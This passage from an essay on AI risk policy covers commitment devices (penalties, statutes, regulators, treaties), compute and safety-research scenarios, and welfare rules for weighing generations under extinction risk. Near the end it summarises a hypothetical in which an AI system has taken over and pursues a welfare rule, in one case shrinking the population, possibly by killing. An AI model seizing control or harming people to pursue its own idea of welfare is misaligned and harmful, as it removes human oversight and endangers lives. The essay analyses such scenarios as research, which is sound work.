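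The best penalty is (1 − β) times the cost of the pause, which here is 0.5 × 6 = 3. If the benefit turns out to be B, the planner then pauses whenever 0.5 × B − 6 is greater than −3. This happens whenever B is greater than 6, the cost of the pause, so the penalty corrects the bias and still lets the planner respond to evidence. It doesn't solve the problem of rivals. If there are even odds that a rival will launch anyway, a biased planner values the pause at 0.25 × 10 − 6 = −3.5, and would rather accept the penalty.

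A company that abandons its own safety policy faces a small penalty, mostly to its reputation. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is keeping a promise. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the six-week delay might just be the normal gap between training runs. Amodei proposes to address such doubts by giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, who can reveal a broken promise but cannot prevent one.

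Statutes are much harder to change than executive guidance because a legislature has to repeal them in public. The 2 percent discount rate that the Biden administration adopted through executive guidance in 2023 lasted 14 months. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei adds that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm. Separate state laws would make the safeguards harder to abandon because opponents would have to repeal each one, but liability works only for harms that leave someone to sue.

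Independent regulators take the decision away from politicians facing the next election. Central banks are the standard example. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth, though countries that dislike inflation may also be more likely to make their banks independent. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe the way they can measure inflation. Lifland expects decisions to block particular models to depend on contested judgement calls, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

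**Treaties** are the only one of these devices that deals directly with foreign rivals. Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. But countries can leave treaties too. Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in December 2011, a year before the end of the period covered by its emissions target. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

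### Promising safety before anyone knows what it costs

Limits on computing power are easier to enforce than many other rules, because data centres are hard to hide. But Gan notes that inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Gan also identifies a problem that would remain even if every laboratory obeyed. Before anyone knows how productive safety research is, a government might promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit delay to 12 months.

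In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Researchers therefore have to halve the danger almost six times, which takes about 17 months with all of a laboratory's computing power. Development takes 18 months at full speed and up to 30 with the permitted delay. If productivity is below the 57 percent threshold mentioned earlier, the safety research takes more than 30 months, so no plan can keep both promises. At 69 percent or more, a plan that starts with a year of safety research can keep them. Between those figures, Gan does not know whether any plan would work.

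Suppose the government makes both promises and research turns out to be half as productive as assumed. Gan's simulation, which slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling, then gives a delay of 25 months. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay is 52 months. Officials would have to break one of the promises, even if they had no present bias and had learned nothing except how hard the problem is.

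A government could promise only to control how laboratories work, for example by requiring them to do their research with older models, which is a stronger version of Amodei's waiting period. Such a rule fixes the dates, but its effect on safety is uncertain. Gan simulates a 21-month lag and finds that if safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer.

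Even if everyone respects a ceiling on monthly danger, the total risk can still be high. Gan's ceiling is about 4.9 percent a month, and staying at that level for 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The safety-first plan is far less risky because the danger stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

That plan also requires great patience. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of what they would otherwise have received, including everything from the first two years. Even if the government were sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, customers would lose about 4 percent over five years and about half over the first two under the version with the smallest losses. A politician facing an election in two years would see these losses and almost no benefits.

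Laboratories would also face a strong temptation to cheat. In Gan's model, a laboratory that resumed development with the usual half of its computing power, instead of the planned eighth, would immediately progress twice as fast. The plan's main protection is that the research comes first, since a later government or chief executive cannot undo what researchers have already learned.

A promise would be more durable if those making it specified in advance which limit they would give up if safety research disappoints, and who would decide that it has. Measuring the productivity of that research early would make the promise easier to keep, because the government would no longer have to plan for the worst case. It would also make excuses easier to check, because a company that dropped a limit citing new evidence would have to show that a measurement had changed.

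## What do other ways of weighing generations recommend?

Most of the calculations so far add up everyone's welfare, with or without a discount rate. Economists and philosophers have proposed other rules, some of which reverse a choice that would stay the same at any discount rate.

Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect ten generations of equal size, starting with the present one. Option A keeps a dangerous technology off the market and gives each generation a welfare of 10. Option B releases the technology, with a 95 percent chance that all ten generations have a welfare of 11 and a 5 percent chance that the present generation has a welfare of 10 and humanity then dies out.

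| Rule | A | B | Choice | B is acceptable if the extinction risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 105 | B | 10% |
| Total welfare, ρ = 1%, 30-year generations | 36.7 | 38.8 | B | 12% |
| Logarithm of total welfare | 4.61 | 4.58 | A | 4% |
| Average welfare of everyone who lives | 10 | 10.95 | B | 100% |
| Welfare of the present generation | 10 | 10.95 | B | 100% |

If never being born counts as zero welfare, B gives every generation a higher expected welfare than A, so discounting cannot change the choice here. The present generation expects 10.95 instead of 10, and each later one expects 0.95 × 11, or 10.45.

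Under the last two rules, B is acceptable at any risk short of certainty. Even if extinction follows, the one generation that lives still gets its 10, so neither the average nor the present generation's own welfare falls below what A offers. This assumes that the present generation lives out its life before the disaster, but an AI catastrophe would probably kill people in the middle of their lives. If it left the present generation with a welfare of 5, B would be acceptable under both rules only at a risk below 17 percent, while the limit under the total welfare rule would fall only from 10 to 9.5 percent.

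### Caution about the whole future

A planner who uses the logarithm dislikes gambling with the total, even at good odds, because a fall from 100 to 10 does as much harm as a rise from 100 to 1,000 does good. One drawback is that a catastrophe that left the present generation with nothing would score minus infinity, so the planner could not accept any risk of it.

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, use a formula without that defect. If X is the total welfare of everyone who lives before humanity ends, they value it at

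(1 − exp(−εX))/ε.

The number ε measures caution about the total, and as it approaches zero the formula becomes the plain sum. The formula includes no pure time preference. With ε = 0.01, A scores 63.2 and B scores 63.9, so the planner still chooses the gamble, B. With ε = 0.02, the scores are 43.2 and 42.7, and the planner chooses A. The section on planning horizons uses the same curve to cap the value of the whole future, but here it represents an attitude to risk.

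Cautious planners still discount ordinary investments because humanity might end early, not because the returns come later. If it does end early, the people who made the sacrifice are among the few who ever lived, and nobody receives the return. *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* (Bommier and Zuber, 2008) shows that this possibility can produce substantial discounting even if the chance of the world ending is infinitesimally small. When yearly welfare w and the extinction hazard h are constant, the discount rate is h + εw, compared with h + ρ in the standard model.

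The two rules can therefore fit the same market interest rate if the modeller chooses ε so that εw equals ρ. Both planners then discount ordinary investments, such as roads and factories, at market rates, but the cautious planner in effect values survival as if ρ were zero. The future that a cut in the hazard protects is worth w/(ρ + h) to the standard planner and w/h to the cautious one, which is 1 + ρ/h times as much. With ρ at 1.5 percent, that is 2.5 times as much at a hazard of 1 percent a year, 16 times at 0.1 percent and 151 times at 0.01 percent.

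Bommier and colleagues compare the two rules in a simple climate model, in which greenhouse gases raise the yearly chance of a collapse that cuts consumption by 85 percent from its starting level. They fit both rules to the growth path in Nordhaus's DICE. In their low-risk case, tripling the pre-industrial stock of carbon adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of collapse. The standard planner hardly changes anything, but the cautious planner switches to cleaner technology after about 15 years and keeps the stock below double its pre-industrial level. In the high-risk case, where carbon adds a hundred times as much risk, the standard planner acts much as the cautious one did in the low-risk case, and the cautious planner immediately spends about 40 percent of output on cutting emissions.

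Replacing discounting with caution about the total thus had roughly the same effect as multiplying the hazard by 100, or as making the collapse nearly fatal instead of merely impoverishing. But the multiple varies, since 1 + ρ/h depends on both numbers. A summary of the 2014 version, *Models as usual for unusual risks?*, puts the value of reducing catastrophic risk at around ten times the standard figure. The abstract of the journal version, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015), *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, reports a "much higher value" and gives no multiple. When the 2013 version lowers ρ from 1.5 to 0.1 percent, the two rules recommend almost the same climate policy, mostly because the standard planner becomes stricter. Changing the rule therefore makes much less difference for a planner who already accepts Stern's ρ.

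The main objection to this kind of caution is that it can make everyone's prospects worse, because a planner who chooses A turns down a gamble from which every generation expects to benefit. Caution can also conflict with fairness. Offered five generations for certain or an even chance of ten or none, a cautious planner takes the five (31.6 against 21.6 with ε = 0.02). The economist Marc Fleurbaey would lean towards the gamble, because a planner may prefer that everyone share the same fate than that some people lose everything while others lose nothing.

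Defenders of caution, including Ralph Keeney and Peter Fishburn, regard a preference for avoiding catastrophe as the natural assumption. Bommier and colleagues don't try to settle the matter. They reply that economists disagree about how cautious to be, and that the standard model assumes no caution at all mainly because this makes the algebra easier. That complaint is fair, but it gives no guidance on the size of ε.

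All these results come from climate policy, but the formula carries over to an AI launch in one step. Suppose a successful launch permanently multiplies yearly welfare by k. The risk cutoff is then

p* = 1 − (h + kεw)/(k(h + εw)).

With k = 1.2, a launch risk of up to 16.7 percent is acceptable under the ordinary sum, whatever the discount rate. With εw at 1.5 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the cautious planner accepts at most 1.0 percent. This planner is already close to the ceiling, so it would gain little from a better world but could still lose nearly everything. At a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the limit rises to 6.7 percent because there is less future to lose.

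Growiec and Prettner make a related point about AI, noting that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death. They suggest that if a society gives extinction risk more weight than its true probability warrants, a modeller can add the excess to ρ. This works for people who overestimate the hazard, but not for people who know the hazard and are especially averse to it, because raising ρ lowers the value of survival. At h = 0.1 percent, moving ρ from 1 to 2 percent cuts the value of a constant future from 91 years to 48, so the model would understate how much a population that dreads extinction wants to avoid it.

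### Rules that change what an extra life is worth

The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any flourishing population, there is some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living that has higher total wellbeing and so counts as better. Several rules are meant to avoid this by changing how much value an additional life adds.

Yew-Kwang Ng proposed number-dampened utilitarianism in 1989. It multiplies average welfare by N^ν, where N is the number of people who ever live. The population weight ν runs from 0, which gives the average view, to 1, which gives the total view.

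Critical-level utilitarianism adds up wᵢ − c for everyone who lives, where wᵢ is a person's welfare and c is the critical level. A new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c, so no number of barely worthwhile lives can outweigh a good world.

Prioritarianism is motivated instead by the idea that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. It adds up f(wᵢ), where f rises ever more slowly as welfare rises. For example, f could be the square root, or the fourth root, which gives stronger priority to the worse off.

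| Rule | A | B | Choice | B is acceptable if the extinction risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-dampened, ν = 0.5 | 31.6 | 33.5 | B | 13% |
| Number-dampened, ν = 0.1 | 12.6 | 13.7 | B | 33% |
| Critical level, c = 5 | 50 | 57.25 | B | 18% |
| Prioritarian, square root | 31.62 | 31.67 | B | 5.1% |
| Prioritarian, fourth root | 17.8 | 17.4 | A | 2.6% |

Small departures from average utilitarianism greatly change the acceptable risk. Raising ν from 0 to 0.1 lowers it from anything short of certainty to 33 percent, while raising ν from 0.1 to 1 lowers it only to 10 percent. The usual objection to the average view is that it makes the choice to have children, or to let humanity continue, depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The planner's choice does depend on past lives in this way. If ten past generations lived at 5, the planner should accept B only at a risk below 20 percent,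 because good future lives now raise the average. A defender can average separately at each date, which removes the dependence on past lives, but then needs a way to combine the dates. Adding the averages makes the rule work like the total view whenever the population is constant.

A critical level makes extinction a smaller loss to the planner, because each missing generation counts only for the welfare it would have had above c. If c were 12, every generation in the example would count as a loss, and the planner would welcome extinction. Critics add that the rule can rank creating one person who suffers above creating many people whose lives are worth living but fall below c. Defenders reply by keeping c low and accepting that a life can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. In AI models, the subsistence level in Growiec and Prettner's utility function already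 works as a critical level, which is why raising it increased the acceptable launch risk so much.

Priority to the worse off pushes towards caution, even though nobody in the example is badly off. Option B's bonus shrinks because it goes to people who already have 10, while each lost generation is a whole life's worth of welfare. Raising γ, the curvature of utility, has the same effect in Jones's models. Critics of prioritarianism say it can reject gambles that improve everyone's prospects, as the fourth root does here. The standard defence is that good prospects are no comfort to those who end up with least, but this does not fit extinction well, because those people do not exist if humanity dies out after the present generation. The defence does apply to people already alive, and among them priority can favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have little time left to wait.

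### What climate models do with these rules

Méjean and colleagues combine three of these ideas in one formula. They average u(consumption) − u(c̄) over everyone who ever lives, where c̄ is a critical level of consumption, and multiply that average by N^ν. The curvature γ also represents aversion to inequality between generations. The formula has no pure time preference, so all discounting comes from the chance that later people never exist.

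Their hazard is 0.1 percent a year, taken from Stern, plus a small amount for each degree of warming beyond the first. Nobody has data to estimate that amount, so they try values from one in ten million to one in a hundred per degree. They compare continuing present trends with limiting warming to 3 or 2 °C.

With γ = 3 and an added hazard of one in a million a year per degree, the average view favours having no climate policy. Raising ν from 0 to 0.1 switches the preference to the 2 °C limit, which the total view also favours. The table above shows the same abrupt switch. If the added hazard is one in 10,000 or more, every combination of ν and γ tested favours 2 °C, so the ethical disagreement no longer affects the choice of policy.

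The average view can favour strict policy here because later generations are richer, so extinction removes the people who would raise the average most. In the A and B example, if welfare under A rose from 10 to 19 over the ten generations and success under B raised each figure by 10 percent, a planner who cared about the average would accept B only at a risk below 24 percent.

A follow-up by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, *When opposites attract*, looks for the best of 250 carbon budgets, which range from 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to hold warming to about 1.5 °C, to 5,800 billion, which would mean more than 6 °C. With γ = 2.5 and ν = 0.5, the best budget is 4,600 billion tonnes if warming has no effect on extinction. It falls to 2,800 billion if each degree of warming adds one in ten million to the annual chance of extinction. At that rate, even a century spent 10 °C above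 pre-industrial temperatures would lower humanity's chance of surviving that century only from 90.479 to 90.471 percent.

Such a small hazard can matter so much because the model adds up its effects over a very long future. In the 2017 study, Méjean and colleagues found that they had to run the model for at least 10,000 years, and that a shorter horizon could wrongly favour doing nothing. They discount those years only for the hazard itself. The result will not convince a sceptic who doubts that anyone can estimate how a tonne of carbon affects survival in the year 9000.

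The follow-up also finds that once policy affects extinction and population size has some weight, both low and high aversion to inequality favour strict climate policy, while moderate aversion favours the loosest. Economists usually expect high aversion to favour weak policy, because it spares the present generation, which is the poorest. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), the published version, explains that higher aversion gives less weight to ordinary damage suffered by rich descendants but more weight to the catastrophe. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) had already found cases that reverse the usual expectation in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*. They pointed out that higher aversion lowers both the cost of climate policy and the benefit of avoiding extinction, so the outcome depends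 on which falls faster.

This alliance is unlikely to hold for AI. In a climate model, growth happens anyway and the planner decides how much of it to give up for safety, whereas in Jones's AI models the dangerous technology produces the growth. Someone with a low γ, who values extra riches highly, favors caution on climate because warming threatens those riches, but the same preference leads Jones's planner to accept a higher extinction risk from AI. The finding about population weight is more likely to apply to AI, because it concerns how bad extinction would be and not the benefits of the risky policy. But an AI that changed birth or death rates would alter N directly, while these climate policies affect N only by delaying extinction.

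Méjean and colleagues find that when each degree of warming adds ten percentage points to the yearly hazard, the best carbon budget becomes looser again. They call this a doom effect, because the future is then so unlikely to arrive that people might as well enjoy the present. Similarly, proportional safety measures lose value when an AI hazard is very high.

One objection is that N^ν has no moral argument of its own and is only a compromise between two views. That is a serious weakness in a theory of what matters, but the formula works well for testing whether a disagreement affects a decision, which is mainly how Méjean and colleagues use it.

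### Rules built for a world without end

Some economists looked for rules that would protect the distant future without asking the present to give up everything. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, starts from two requirements. A rule must not be a "dictatorship of the present", which ignores everyone born after some date, and it must not be a "dictatorship of the future", which ignores any finite number of early generations. Discounted utilitarianism fails the first requirement, since for any discount rate there is a generation beyond which nothing makes a noticeable difference to the total. A long-run average fails the second. Under some technical conditions, the rules that pass both have the form

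W = a × Σ λₜwₜ + (1 − a) × (the level welfare approaches in the very long run),

where the weights λₜ shrink over time and add up to one, and a lies between 0 and 1. Neither half is acceptable by itself, but the sum responds to both the near and the distant future.

In the A and B example, all ten generations come to an end under either option, so the long-run term is zero and this rule favours B, just as the discounted sum does alone. Suppose instead that humanity lasts for ever unless B destroys it, and that B's benefit lasts only ten generations, after which survivors live at 10 under either option. With ρ = 1 percent, B gains 0.53 on the discounted term but loses 0.5 on the long-run term, where it offers 0.95 × 10 rather than 10. The planner chooses A if the long-run term has more than about 52 percent of the weight.

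Multiplying the long-run level by the chance of survival is an addition to Chichilnisky's rule, which assumes an endless world to avoid an unknown final date. If the extinction hazard stays constant, however small it is, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, so the long-run term vanishes and only ordinary discounting remains. With this addition, the rule protects the distant future only if humanity has a real chance of lasting for ever, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

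A practical objection is that the rule may have no best plan. No finite delay affects the long-run term, so a planner can always do a little better by favouring the present for one more generation and turning to the distant future afterwards. Chichilnisky replies with a model of a renewable resource in which the rule leads to a discount rate that falls towards zero, so the two terms conflict less and less over time. Chichilnisky also cites experiments in which people's discount rates fall with distance in time.

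Sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra developed, keeps discounting when the future is better off and suspends it when the future is worse off. It works backwards from later generations:

Wₜ = (1 − δ)wₜ + δWₜ₊₁ if wₜ ≤ Wₜ₊₁, and Wₜ = Wₜ₊₁ otherwise.

Here δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and Wₜ₊₁ sums up the welfare of everyone after generation t. A generation that is better off than its successors gets no weight. The rule is motivated by the idea that discounting seems fair when it spares a poor generation from saving for richer ones, but unfair when it lets a rich generation impoverish its descendants. Dietz and Asheim (2011), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, applied the rule in a version of DICE with uncertain damages. In some simulated futures people became poorer than today, and the rule then justified deeper emission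 cuts than ordinary discounting did.

Critics can object that the rule gives no weight to a benefit to the present, however large, once the present is slightly better off than the future. Defenders can answer that the present regains its ordinary weight as soon as the two are equally well off.

The rule's formula doesn't settle how to score extinction, because it was built for a fixed list of generations and the nine missing ones have no welfare to enter. If the planner leaves them out, B's extinction branch scores 10 and B wins at any level of risk. If the planner enters zeros, the present generation looks far better off than its successors and loses all its weight, so the branch scores 0 and B wins only if the risk is below 9 percent.

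Zuber and Asheim's rank-discounted utilitarianism (2012) discounts welfare by rank instead of date. It ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies the welfare of the person at rank r by δ^(r−1). In a growing economy, later people are better off, so their welfare is discounted much as it would be under ordinary discounting. If welfare falls over time, later people are worse off and get the most weight. The rule therefore treats all dates alike without requiring unlimited sacrifice from a poor present generation.

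The original version also assumed a fixed population. Asheim and Zuber extended it in 2014 by subtracting a critical level from each person's welfare before ranking. If each generation is one person, δ is 0.8 and the critical level is zero, A scores 44.6 and B scores 47.1, and B is acceptable if the risk is below 11 percent. But the extension caps the value of survival at a low level. Ten generations at a welfare of 10 are worth 44.6, and a million such generations are worth no more than 50. The extension is therefore open to the same objection as a positive ρ, that it makes a long future count for little.

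That ceiling also lets the rule avoid the repugnant conclusion, since endless lives of low quality can never add up to much. Critics can object that what a new person adds depends on how many others there are, as it does on the average view. A defender would accept this but reply that the weight at least depends on how well off people are, not on when they were born.

### Rules written for an AI planner

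Growiec and Prettner define three welfare rules for a case in which an AI system has taken over and tries to serve human welfare. The first counts total welfare in each year, the second average welfare, and the third, after John Rawls, only the welfare of the worst-off person. All three multiply each year's result by the chance that humanity is still alive, discount it at ρ, and add up the years.

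With one representative person in each generation and no discounting, all three rules give the same answer to the A and B example, 100 against 105. They disagree about population growth and about inequality among people alive at the same time, but the survival of a constant, equal population is worth the same under each. An economist who reports that an AI model "uses average welfare" may mean the sum of each generation's average, under which extinction is a very large loss, or the average over everyone who ever lives, under which extinction can be no loss at all.

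The three rules differ much more in what a powerful AI system might do if it followed them. Growiec and Prettner expect a system that maximised total welfare to create an enormous population with lives barely worth living. A system that maximised average welfare would try to keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. One that followed the Rawlsian rule would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even an AI system aligned with human welfare in principle could produce bad outcomes for many people, because no single set of weights would match what everyone wants.

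They also doubt that the public's attitude to risk will decide the matter. They think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably choose whether to take the gamble, and that the public record of these people suggests an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.
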